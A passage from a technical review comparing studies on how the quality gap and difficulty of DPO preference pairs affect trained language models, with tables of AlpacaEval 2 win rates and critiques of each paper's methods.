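Designers who pair the best of several sampled answers with the worst commonly sample five per prompt. Sampling more answers widens the quality gap, but Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, a separate paper from the one on hard prompts, that this soon stops helping. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 45.2% with 5 samples, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400.

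To find out why, Xiao and colleagues drew 200 answers to each UltraFeedback prompt and scored them with ArmoRM, an open reward model. For each prompt, they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores and picked the answers closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ, along with the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring answers. These seven positions give 21 combinations of a better and a worse answer. They trained four starting models with DPO on each combination, producing 84 trained models. Both answers in every pair came from the starting model, so the gap could widen without any change in which model wrote the answers.

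The table shows length-controlled win rates (%) when the chosen response is always the one at μ + 2σ. The width of the last gap is an estimate that assumes the scores are normally distributed.

| Rejected response | Quality gap | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| μ + σ | 1σ | 34.63 | 15.86 | 21.90 | 11.23 |
| μ | 2σ | 47.81 | 18.55 | 26.75 | 16.66 |
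| μ − σ | 3σ | 47.73 | 18.85 | 30.54 | 17.48 |
| μ − 2σ | 4σ | 48.18 | 19.45 | 32.62 | 18.09 |
| Lowest of 200 | about 4.75σ | 42.63 | 14.82 | 30.91 | 15.33 |

All four models did best when the rejected response was at μ − 2σ and worse when it was the lowest-scoring answer, as premise 4 predicts. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 43.11%, about five points below its best result.

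The peak is fairly flat, though. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rates at gaps of 2σ, 3σ and 4σ differ by less than half a point. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, so a win rate near 48% has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, and these differences could easily be due to chance. Only Mistral-7B-Instruct gained much between 2σ and 4σ. For the other three models, a designer who avoids the narrowest gap and the very lowest answers would do about as well with almost any gap in between.

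### Why the lowest answers did worse

The decline at the wide end may occur because the gap is too wide, or because the lowest-scoring answers make poor rejected responses for some other reason. Xiao and colleagues' results help separate these explanations.

If scores follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest of 200 answers lie on average about 2.75σ from the mean. Pairing the highest with the answer at μ − 2σ therefore produces about the same gap as pairing the answer at μ + 2σ with the lowest, but the two pairings gave very different results.

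| Pair (chosen, rejected) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest, μ − 2σ | 48.12 | 19.07 | 34.23 | 19.59 |
| μ + 2σ, lowest | 42.63 | 14.82 | 30.91 | 15.33 |

Every model did 3 to 6 points better when a better chosen response widened the gap than when a worse rejected response did. With 400 samples per prompt, the difference for Llama-3-8B-Instruct grew to almost ten points (49.09% against 39.35%). Real scores may have a longer tail at the bottom than at the top, in which case the worse rejected response would widen the gap more than the better chosen one. Even so, the lowest-scoring responses themselves seem a more likely cause of the decline than the width of the gap.

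Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, because training on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers gave the lowest training loss of the six datasets they tracked but not the best model. They also argue theoretically that a very wide reward gap saturates the sigmoid in the DPO loss and leaves little to learn. This argument substitutes the reward model's scores for the margin of the model being trained, which is zero for every pair at the start. The score gaps also appear too small to saturate the sigmoid. In the paper's two example prompts, ArmoRM's scores have standard deviations of about 0.004 and 0.010, so even the widest gap would be only about 0.05, where the sigmoid is nearly straight.

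Another possibility is that the lowest-scoring of 200 answers often has a gross defect, such as stopping halfway or drifting into another language. A model could quickly learn to avoid that defect without learning much about what makes an ordinary answer good. Xiao and colleagues didn't check the lowest-scoring answers for such defects, so this is a guess. Very improbable answers may also set off the squeezing effect, in which lowering the probability of one output shifts most of that probability to the output that was already most likely.

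Rejected responses at μ − 3σ and μ − 4σ did about as badly as the lowest answer. This result adds little, because under a bell curve about three quarters of prompts would have no answer below μ − 3σ among 200 samples. For those prompts, the answer closest to μ − 3σ or μ − 4σ is the lowest answer.

Their recommended recipe uses the lowest-scoring of five random answers as the rejected response and the highest-scoring answer from a much larger sample as the chosen one. They describe the lowest of five as a stand-in for μ − 2σ, although it averages only about μ − 1.2σ if scores are normally distributed. With this recipe, win rates mostly rose as the sample for the chosen response grew from 5 to 200 answers.

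The gap alone doesn't determine the result, even among ordinary answers. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a gap of 2σ gave a win rate of 38.79% with the chosen response at μ, 43.71% at μ + σ and 47.81% at μ + 2σ. Raising both responses by 2σ therefore raised the win rate by nine points, far more than widening the gap from 2σ to 4σ did. A comparison of narrow and wide gaps could easily confound the two effects if the quality of the chosen response also varies.

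### Three ranges of ratings in UltraFeedback

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured the quality gap in each UltraFeedback pair as the difference between the two answers' ratings, which come with the dataset and were assigned by a language model. The difference is below 1.5 in about half of the 61,000 pairs. Pang and colleagues divided the pairs into three levels by this difference, drew 5,000 at random from each level, and trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each sample.

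Wider gaps gave better models. Both the length-controlled and the ordinary win rate on AlpacaEval 2 were higher after training on the wide-gap sample than on the narrow-gap one. Training on wide gaps also lowered the loss faster and produced larger model margins. These results agree with Xiao and colleagues' on the rising side of the curve, though the two studies used different answers and measured quality differently.

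However, three levels are too few to show where a peak lies, and averaging over the widest level would hide a decline confined to the most extreme pairs. The samples may also differ in more than the gap. The answers in UltraFeedback come from many models, so pairs with a wide gap may contain higher-quality chosen responses or more answers from very weak models. Pang and colleagues held the number of pairs constant but not these properties.

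### Imitating the chosen response when the gap is small

Pang and colleagues kept the small-gap pairs but changed the loss on them. Their method, *MixDPO*, sorts the pairs from wide gaps to narrow ones and uses DPO on those with a rating difference of at least 0.5. It then uses supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses of the remaining 7,387 pairs. This raises the probability of those responses directly, so it avoids likelihood displacement on these pairs.

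The table compares MixDPO with DPO on the full dataset. The first two columns are AlpacaEval 2 win rates and the third is the Arena-Hard win rate, all in percent.

| Starting model and method | Length-controlled | Ordinary | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 9.37 | 16.77 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixDPO | 14.42 | 36.65 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 5.14 | 4.72 | 10.0 |
| Mistral-7B, MixDPO | 7.67 | 6.71 | 10.2 |

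MixDPO did better than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 with both models, but on Arena-Hard it did worse with Llama-3-8B and only slightly better with Mistral-7B. The paper's claim of consistent improvement is therefore too strong.

Several changes contribute to these figures, and sorting the pairs helped by itself. Pang and colleagues also compared three ways to finish the same training run: continuing with DPO on the small-gap pairs, stopping before them, or imitating the chosen responses in those pairs. Imitation clearly raised the length-controlled win rate over stopping, but not the ordinary win rate. They suggest that imitation counteracts preference training's tendency to lengthen answers, which would explain why the gain appears mainly after correcting for length.

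The benefit also depends heavily on how many pairs go to imitation.

| Pairs for imitation | Share of the dataset | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating difference below 0.5 | about 12% | 14.42 | 36.65 |
| Below 1 | about 30% | 6.48 | 25.47 |
| Below 1.5 | about 50% | 3.80 | 2.61 |

When half of the dataset was moved to imitation, the ordinary win rate fell below the starting model's 10.19%. Imitation comes last in MixDPO, so a long imitation stage may undo much of the improvement from DPO.

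The title of the paper suggests that small-gap preferences are useful, but the imitation loss does not include the rejected response. Swapping the labels of two equally good answers would only give the model a different good answer to copy. The experiment therefore supports using the *answers* in small-gap pairs, but the comparison between them may still have no value. It also does not show whether imitating chosen responses from wide-gap pairs at the end of training would have worked just as well.

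### Easier pairs with an oracle

If wrong labels cause the poor results with small gaps, those pairs should become more useful once the labels are reliable. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues, in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, approached this by assuming access to an *oracle*, a reward model whose scores they treat as the truth. They defined difficulty as the oracle's reward gap and tested three kinds of training: reward models, DPO and GRPO. (GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer's reward with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt.)

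Easier pairs consistently produced better models than harder ones, particularly when the starting model was small. The advantage remained when the researchers added noise to the reward estimates. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the compute.

When the oracle also labels the pairs, no labels are wrong, but training on pairs with small quality gaps still gives worse results. Wrong labels therefore can't be the only reason to avoid small gaps. The gradient weight doesn't explain the result either, because it depends on the model margin, not the quality gap. The advantage of large gaps must come from something else, perhaps higher-quality chosen responses or larger and more consistent differences between the two answers.

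This counts against a simple transfer from contrastive learning, where the hardest negatives became the most useful once the labels were reliable and the training was stable. It doesn't settle whether the gap can be too wide, because the easiest fifth of a dataset is a broad group, and the decline that Xiao and colleagues found appeared only at its extreme. The oracle is also an idealization, since in practice a designer has to estimate the gap with a reward model that may have systematic faults.

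### Dropping the pairs that a trained model finds hard

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, define difficulty by a model's behaviour. They split the dataset at random into two halves, train a helper model with DPO on each half, and measure each helper's DPO loss on the half it did not see. They do this three times, training six helpers in all, and average the three losses for each pair. A high loss means a small or negative model margin. When the loss is above 0.69, the margin is negative, so the helper ranks the response labelled as rejected above the chosen one.

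This *validation loss* seems to reflect a stable property of each pair. Gao and colleagues also recorded a learning step for each of 300 test pairs, which is the training step after which a model's margin on the pair stayed above 0.4. Models learned the pairs in a similar order across 40 runs with four models and different training data. Within each model, the pairs' average learning step had a rank correlation of about 0.93 with their average validation loss.

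In one experiment, researchers trained four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on a smaller dataset of about 7,000 pairs from the company Argilla. When they presented the pairs from easiest to hardest, the win rate rose, then fell once training reached the hard pairs. On UltraFeedback, the hard pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4% across the four models. Presenting only the easy pairs in random order worked about as well as sorting them, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the hard pairs.

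Their method, *Selective DPO*, trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback. Compared with ordinary DPO, it raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 15.1% to 27.1% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 24.9% for Llama-3-8B. On Arena-Hard, Mistral-7B improved from 10.4% to 17.0% and Llama-3-8B from 15.9% to 24.1%.

These figures probably overstate the effect of selection. Gao and colleagues took the ordinary DPO results from another paper but tuned the learning rate for their own method. They also chose the 50% share after evaluating models on the AlpacaEval 2 questions, although with a reward model as the judge. The curves for easy and hard pairs are a fairer comparison, because Gao and colleagues tuned the learning rate for random order and used the same rate for the other orders.

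Selective DPO did less well in a later test by Pang and colleagues, who used the published validation losses and GPT-4.1 as the judge. On Llama-3-8B, it raised the ordinary win rate from 16.77% to 30.43% but lowered the length-controlled win rate from 9.37% to 8.85%. On Mistral-7B, the length-controlled rate fell from 5.14% to 3.91%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO tends to lengthen answers, which could explain much of the difference between the two measures.

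Dropping hard pairs can also weaken particular skills. On a test of school mathematics, Mistral-7B scored 40.7% before preference training, 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO, which kept the easiest 50% of pairs. Keeping the easiest 60% raised the score to 28.6%. Gao and colleagues say the score fell because many hard pairs involve mathematics and because the model often wrote correct answers in a conversational style that the test did not accept.

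Validation loss is a poor guide to the quality gap. When Gao and colleagues used it to divide the pairs into easy, medium and difficult groups, the quality gaps measured by ArmoRM and GPT-4 overlapped heavily between the groups. In one pair near the middle of the ranking, the task is to add 62,944,725 and 438,869,736,559,012. The chosen response is correct and the rejected one is wrong, so the quality gap is wide, but the two may be hard for a 7-billion-parameter model to tell apart. Gao and colleagues' results are therefore evidence about pairs that are hard for a model, and only indirectly about pairs with a small quality gap.

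### Label errors among the hardest pairs

Hard pairs may do harm because some are mislabelled. If a pair's label conflicts with the pattern in the other labels, a model trained on the other pairs will favour the rejected response, and the pair will have a high validation loss. Gao and colleagues tested this explanation by flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of the Argilla pairs. The win rate still dropped when training reached those pairs, so the researchers concluded that label noise isn't the main cause.

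The test can detect wrong labels only if most of the flipped pairs have them. Suppose a quarter of the hardest 40% of pairs have wrong labels. In a dataset of 7,000 pairs, that is 700 out of 2,800. Flipping all 2,800 labels corrects those 700 but makes the other 2,100 wrong.

| Share of wrong labels before flipping | Share after flipping | Effect to expect |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | Much worse |
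| 25% | 75% | Worse |
| 50% | 50% | None |
| 75% | 25% | Better |

No improvement would be expected if up to 50% of the labels were wrong. A minority of wrong labels can still do harm, especially because DPO gives more weight to pairs on which the model disagrees with the label. Removing or correcting only the mislabeled pairs would be a better test.

Gao and colleagues came closer to this on UltraFeedback by flipping only the labels that ArmoRM classified as wrong. The length-controlled win rate rose slightly, from 15.1% to 15.4% for Mistral-7B and from 18.2% to 19.1% for Llama-3-8B. This is better evidence that label errors explain only part of the problem, though it depends on how accurately ArmoRM identifies those errors.

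Some of the hardest pairs look mislabelled. In the three Argilla pairs with the lowest validation loss, the rejected response is full of giggling and bouncing, while the chosen one answers the question. In one of the three with the highest loss, the question is whether a sentence about paying for World Cup tickets follows from a text. The chosen response is an excited ramble about passports, and the rejected one is the single word "Yes". A model that had learned to avoid such rambling would prefer "Yes", contrary to the label. Gao and colleagues describe the hardest examples as likely to be mislabelled. They also found a larger drop on UltraFeedback, which is known to contain wrong labels, than on the cleaner Argilla data.

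### Larger models and harder pairs

Gao and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that the hardest pairs exceed the model's capacity. To test it, they trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on the Argilla pairs, from easiest to hardest, and fitted a parabola to the win rates from ten runs per size. The fitted win rate peaked after 64% of the pairs for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion one and 81% for the 14-billion one.

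This suggests that a larger model can use a larger share of the hard pairs. A pair of long calculations may be noise to a model that can't do the arithmetic, while a more capable model can learn from it. The 7-billion-parameter model also did slightly worse with the 3-billion-parameter model's ranking of the pairs than with its own, so difficulty seems to depend partly on the model.

Label errors could produce the same pattern. If the larger model is better at recognizing wrong labels, it will rank more of them near the very end, and the harm will begin later. The peak would then move even if no pair were too difficult for the smaller model. Wibisono and colleagues found that small models benefit most from easy pairs. This gives the capacity explanation some independent support, because their oracle should remove most label errors. Neither result gives designers a fixed share of pairs to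 keep, and the capacity experiment used ArmoRM as the judge instead of people or an independent language model.

### Keeping only the hardest tenth

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, by Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), recommends the opposite selection. Qi and colleagues measure each pair's margin with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that has already been through preference training, keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest margins, and train a different model on them.

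Tülu 3 8B was trained with DPO on parts of four datasets: SHP, which contains human preferences, and three synthetic datasets. The table gives length-controlled win rates (%) on AlpacaEval 2. Before preference training, the model scored 2.57%.

| Dataset | All pairs | Random 10% | Hardest 10% | Selective DPO baseline, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.84 | 16.58 | 17.92 | 16.58 |
| Skywork | 18.13 | 19.60 | 20.56 | 17.46 |
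| UltraFeedback | 18.44 | 17.53 | 18.41 | 16.69 |
| RLHFlow | 18.74 | 18.57 | 19.85 | 18.09 |

The hardest tenth beat a random tenth on every dataset, but by only 0.9 to 1.3 points. With 805 questions, a gap this small could be chance on any one dataset, but chance is less likely to explain a gap in the same direction on all four. On Skywork, a random tenth also beat the full dataset, so part of the hardest tenth's gain over the full dataset came from training on fewer pairs.

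They also trained reward models from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and tested their accuracy on RewardBench. Training on the hardest tenth of the pairs gave higher accuracy than training on a random tenth for all four datasets, with the largest gain for Skywork (75.9% against 71.9%). It beat training on the full dataset only for SHP (70.6% against 70.1%).

Qi and colleagues argue for small margins because, among pairs with a margin of zero or more, the DPO weight is largest at zero. But they rank pairs by the numerical margin instead of its distance from zero, so the most negative margins come first. If the selecting model scores the rejected response higher in more than 10% of the pairs, as is common in preference data, every pair in the hardest tenth has a negative margin and near ties aren't selected. The method may therefore select pairs where the model's scores strongly contradict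 the labels, which the argument for small margins doesn't cover.

On SHP, reward models trained on the hardest 5% of pairs reached an accuracy of 62.8%, compared with 70.6% for the hardest 10%, 71.1% for the hardest 15% and 70.1% for the full dataset. A shortage of data seems an unlikely cause, because the hardest 5% is about 19,000 pairs, whereas 6,100 pairs from UltraFeedback were enough for 73.3%. Many of the hardest pairs may have wrong labels, which the larger selections dilute.

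### Two opposite recommendations

Gao et al. and Qi et al. both rank pairs by a trained model's margin, but differences between their experiments prevent a direct comparison.

Gao and colleagues train their selector on the same dataset it selects from, starting from the same model that they later train on the selected pairs. A small or negative margin then suggests that the pair is too difficult for this model or conflicts with the other labels in the dataset. Qi and colleagues instead use a selector that was trained on other preference data. When its ranking contradicts a label, the label may be wrong, or the pair may reflect something the selector never learned. Pairs of the second kind could be useful for training another model.

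The two papers also keep different amounts of data. Gao and colleagues remove half of UltraFeedback and compare the rest with the full dataset. They warn that keeping too small a share leaves only the simplest examples. Qi and colleagues limit every selection method to 10%, including the baseline they attribute to Gao and colleagues. That baseline may fail because 10% is too little for its selection rule, so its poor scores don't show that the easiest half would do badly. Qi and colleagues also say it uses a reward model's uncertainty, which Selective DPO doesn't use, so their version may differ from the original.

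Training order matters too. In Gao and colleagues' sorted runs, the model trains on hard pairs after it has learned the easy ones, and the hard pairs may undo some of that learning. Qi and colleagues train on hard pairs alone. Hard pairs could do slightly better than random pairs when used alone and still do harm at the end of a longer run.

None of this fully explains the conflict, especially since Deng and colleagues found that pairs with the most negative implicit margins did the most damage. The evidence for dropping hard pairs shows larger effects and comes from more than one group, but the gains may partly reflect longer answers. The evidence for keeping only the hardest pairs rests on small differences and an argument that doesn't match the selection rule. A fair test would use one selector to take the easiest, middle and hardest parts of the same dataset, compare them at several matched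 budgets, tune the learning rate for each, and treat pairs with negative margins as a separate group. It would also measure the quality gap, without which neither model-margin ranking can be used to test premise 4.

### The five studies compared

| Study | Measure of difficulty | Models trained | Data and budget | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Gap between ArmoRM scores, in standard deviations | Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, two versions of each | 200 answers per UltraFeedback prompt, one pair per prompt, 21 combinations | Best or near best at about 4σ; worse at 1σ and with the lowest answers | The lowest answers may do harm for reasons other than the gap |
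| Pang and colleagues | Difference between language-model ratings | Llama-3-8B for the three levels; several models for MixDPO | 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs per level | Wider gaps do better; imitating about 12% of chosen responses helps on AlpacaEval 2 | Three broad levels; other properties of the answers may vary with the gap |
| Wibisono and colleagues | Reward gap according to an oracle | Reward models and language models of different sizes | Selections down to the easiest 20% | Easier pairs do better, most of all for small models | Idealized oracle; easier against harder doesn't locate a peak |
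| Gao and colleagues | DPO loss of helper models on unseen pairs | Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters; Qwen-2.5 from 3 to 14 billion | Easiest 50% of UltraFeedback; easiest 60% of the Argilla data | Dropping the hardest pairs helps; larger models can use more of them | Measures model margin; label errors remain a possible cause |
| Qi and colleagues | DPO margin of a separate, already trained model | Tülu 3 8B with DPO; reward models from Gemma 2 2B | Hardest 10% of four datasets | About one point better than a random 10% with DPO | Small gains; the ranking puts negative margins first |

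## What else changes when the gap widens

Widening the gap in a preference pair means replacing at least one response, and the new response will differ from the old one in more than its score. Using the best of 50 samples as the preferred response, instead of the best of five, widens the gap but also gives the model a better answer to learn from. Taking the rejected response from a much smaller model also widens the gap, but the rejected answers may then be longer, more repetitive or formatted differently. These other differences could account for part of the effect that researchers attribute to the gap.

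### Better chosen responses at the same gap

Xiao and colleagues' results hinted that raising the quality of both responses matters more than widening the gap between them. Pan and colleagues tested this more directly with Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model trained on demonstrations but not yet on preferences. They collected responses to about 41,600 UltraFeedback prompts, scored them with a reward model, and ranked five per prompt as best, high, medium, low and worst. They then used DPO to train the model on different pairings of these ranks. For each pairing, the table gives the average difference in reward score and the trained model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which was 12.7% before DPO.

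| Chosen response | Rejected response | Average gap | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | High | 2.29 | 33.6 |
| Best | Medium | 3.25 | 34.2 |
| Best | Low | 3.97 | 34.5 |
| Best | Worst | 7.61 | 36.5 |
| High | Worst | 5.32 | 30.9 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.36 | 26.7 |
| Low | Worst | 3.64 | 25.8 |

When the best response was always chosen, more than tripling the gap raised the win rate by 2.9 points. When the worst response was always rejected, roughly doubling the gap raised the win rate by 10.7 points, because the chosen response improved as well. Pairing the best response with the second best also worked better than pairing the second best with the worst, although the gap was less than half as wide.

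In a second experiment, Pan and colleagues used UltraFeedback's original responses to build six datasets in which the quality of the chosen response and its gap from the rejected one vary more independently. The table lists the datasets by the average reward score of the chosen response. The scores are negative, so those closer to zero are better.

| Chosen score | Gap | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
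| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

The win rates follow exactly the same order as the scores of the chosen responses. Using chosen responses with higher scores added 8.7 points at a gap of about 3.5 and 7.1 points at a gap of about 1.4. When the chosen responses were identical, widening the gap added only 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other, differences small enough to be due to chance.

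The chosen score rose by 2.2 and 3.0 reward points in the first two comparisons, and the gap widened by 1.6 and 3.2 points in the other two. Per reward point, better chosen responses added 2.3 to 4.0 points of win rate and a wider gap added 0.3 to 0.9, so the difference is still large after adjusting for the size of each change. However, improving the chosen response at a constant gap requires improving the rejected one equally, so the larger figures measure the effect of improving both.

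Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the rejected response does not reliably predict performance. That seems slightly too strong for UltraFeedback, where the win rate rose at every step as the rejected response got worse. So did the scores on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and IFEval, which tests instruction following. None of these measures declined at the widest gap, as premise 4 would predict, but the worst of a handful of responses is much less extreme than the worst of 200.

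### When DPO reduces to imitation

Pan and colleagues also describe a case in which the rejected responses have almost no effect. Suppose the chosen responses are fixed, while the rejected ones are fresh samples from the model being trained. If the model margins are small, the weight σ(−m) is close to one half for every pair, and the gradient is roughly

−(β/2) · [ average of ∇ log π(y_c | x) − average of ∇ log π(y_r | x) ]

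The second average is zero. Averaging ∇ log π over the model's own samples means multiplying it by π and summing over all responses, which gives the gradient of the total probability. That total is always 1, so its gradient is 0. This leaves only the gradient for imitating the chosen responses. The next term in the approximation adds a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

The experiments agree fairly well with this calculation. On UltraFeedback, this form of DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for plain imitation of the same chosen responses. On Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset, the win rates were 19.0% and 18.7%.

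Pan and colleagues say that the quality of the chosen responses sets an upper limit on what DPO can achieve. That would follow if DPO always worked like imitation, but the second average vanishes only when the rejected responses come from the model itself. Rejected responses from a weaker model can push the trained model in a direction that imitation would not.

### Weak pairs that improve a stronger model

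For this second case, the *delta learning hypothesis* of Geng and colleagues predicts that preference training on a pair of weak answers can make the model's own answers better than both.

In the clearest test, Geng and colleagues defined the better response as the one with more bold section headings. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which wrote 5.9 headings per answer on average.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
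|---|---|
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Imitate answers with 2 headings | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

Imitation moved the model towards the examples, while DPO moved it in the direction of the difference between the chosen and rejected responses and far past both, until it made nearly every word a heading. The reversed pairs had the opposite effect and the equal pairs had almost none, so the change came from the difference between the responses and not from preference training itself. The density-ratio formula for DPO allows this overshoot when β is small.

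A second experiment used ordinary answers to 50,000 prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family. Before training, the larger model averaged 63.9 over eight benchmarks. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, while DPO with its own answers chosen over the smaller model's raised it to 64.3. DPO with the labels reversed, so that the smaller model's answers were chosen and the larger model's own were rejected, lowered the average to 63.2. This reversed setup is close to the case where DPO reduces to imitation.

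Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tülu-3-8B-SFT, using about 265,000 prompts, with the larger model's answer as the chosen response. The table gives averages over 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Score of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Tülu after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
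| Original Tülu 3 data | several stronger models | 63.0 |

The best of these recipes matched the original data, although GPT-4o rated its chosen responses at only 3.98 out of 5 on average, against 4.44 for the original ones. GPT-4o also disagreed with the size-based label on about a fifth of the recipe's pairs, but relabelling them with GPT-4o gave an average of 62.9, no better than before.

To study the size of the gap, Geng and colleagues trained a model on each of the 21 possible pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Performance rose with the average gap until the gap reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, and then levelled off. It showed no clear decline even for pairings with much wider gaps.

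Pairing 72B over 32B and 72B over 14B left the model worse than it was before training. Both responses in a pair lost probability during training, as in other cases of displacement. Geng and colleagues suggest that this drop does more damage when both responses are much better than the model's own, because training then makes good behaviour less likely. A small gap between two excellent answers may therefore be riskier than the same gap between two mediocre ones.

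The later Olmo 3 recipe builds its pairs the same way, but its chosen responses came from a strong model. It is therefore better evidence for deliberately creating a gap than for the claim that weak chosen responses are good enough.

### Why the difference can point the right way

Geng and colleagues support the hypothesis with a proof for a much simpler model. A *student* classifies random points x by the sign of θ₀·x, where θ₀ is a list of weights, and the correct answers come from another list, θ*. Two teachers with weights θ_c and θ_r label the same points. Training raises the probability of the better teacher's labels and lowers that of the worse teacher's. If all the weight vectors have length 1, the average update is proportional to

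θ_c − θ_r

Each teacher's weights consist of a part along θ* and an error at right angles to it. The better teacher has the larger part along θ*, so the difference points towards θ* even if both teachers are worse than the student. Write α₀, α_c and α_r for the cosines between θ* and the weights of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Training at first improves the student if

(α_c − α_r) · (1 − α₀²) > α₀ · (overlap between the student's error and the difference of the teachers' errors)

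In high dimensions, two unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap is usually small. For a student that is right 80% of the time and teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time, the left side is about 0.096. With 2,000 dimensions, the right side is typically about 0.013, positive or negative.

The proof shows that improvement is possible, but in this example, if the errors don't overlap at all, stopping at the best point raises the student's accuracy from 80% to only about 80.2%. Training for much longer lowers it towards 57%, below either teacher, because the student's weights end up pointing along the difference and the teachers' errors dominate. The theorem therefore can't explain a gain of six points on language benchmarks. It also assumes that the teachers' errors are unrelated, whereas language models trained on similar text probably share many errors.

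### Chosen quality against the gap

Pan et al. and Geng et al. trained the same starting model with the same loss, but they drew different conclusions. Pan et al. conclude that the quality of the chosen responses matters most, while Geng et al. conclude that the gap matters most once the chosen responses are good enough.

Diminishing returns in both properties would explain much of this. Geng and colleagues found little benefit from widening the gap beyond 0.55, and Pan and colleagues also argue that making rejected responses worse has limited value once the contrast is sufficient. The narrowest average gap in Pan and colleagues' experiments may already have been past that point. Geng and colleagues also found that improving the chosen responses stopped helping much once they matched the model's own level. Many of the low-scoring chosen responses in UltraFeedback may be below that level.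 If so, improving them would help a great deal. The two papers measure quality on different scales, so we can't check this explanation by comparing their numbers.

The benchmarks also differ. When Pan and colleagues held the gap constant, improving the chosen responses added 7 to 9 points on AlpacaEval 2 but only 0.7 to 3.1 points on tests of knowledge, instruction following and school mathematics. Geng and colleagues average over 11 benchmarks, including AlpacaEval 2. The choice of benchmarks is not the whole explanation, because on AlpacaEval 2 alone Geng and colleagues' weak pairs still did better than the original Tülu 3 data (36.1% against 32.8%).

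Pan and colleagues' design separates the two effects better because it changes one response while keeping the other fixed. Geng and colleagues compare chosen models by the best result each one gave with any rejected model, so the gap can vary along with chosen quality. Their results do show, however, that a model can surpass the source of its chosen responses, which contradicts the idea that the source sets a ceiling. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that a designer who already has good chosen responses will gain little by looking for worse rejected ones.

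### Colour, shape and easy negatives

A wide gap can also make a pair easy to separate for the wrong reason. In Geng and colleagues' data, the rejected answers came from the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and averaged about 1,320 tokens, while the preferred answers came from the 1.5-billion version and averaged 780. Geng and colleagues suspect that the small models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. A model trained on these pairs could reduce its loss considerably just by learning to avoid long, repetitive text.

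Contrastive learning has a similar problem. In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) use the term *feature suppression* for when an encoder uses some of the features that distinguish images and ignores the rest. They trained 33 encoders on artificial images that varied in colour, shape and texture, with ten values of each. Encoders with a lower InfoNCE loss were better at representing colour but worse at shape and texture. In another test, the researchers pasted handwritten digits onto photographs of objects. Encoders with a lower loss recognised the digits better but the objects worse.

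More thorough training would not necessarily help. Robinson and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions with unlimited negatives, an encoder can reach the lowest possible loss whether or not it represents a given feature. If the other features are enough to tell the images apart, learning one more does not lower the loss.

Harder negatives changed which features the encoders learned. With a high temperature, or little emphasis on hard negatives, the encoders represented colour well and the other features badly. With a low temperature or strong emphasis, they represented shape and texture better and colour worse. A second proof explains why by showing that if the anchor, positive and negatives all share certain features, every encoder that minimizes the loss on such examples ignores those features, because they can't help to separate the examples. For instance, if the anchor is a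 red cup and the negatives are other red cups, the encoder has to use shape to tell them apart, and recording that the cup is red doesn't reduce the loss.

To avoid this exchange, Robinson and colleagues lower the positive's similarity to the anchor and raise each negative's by the same fixed amount, then average the resulting loss with the ordinary one. The encoder has to separate the images by a wider margin, which encourages it to use several features at once. They report that this reduced suppression and improved results on photographs and medical images.

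### Style and content in preference pairs

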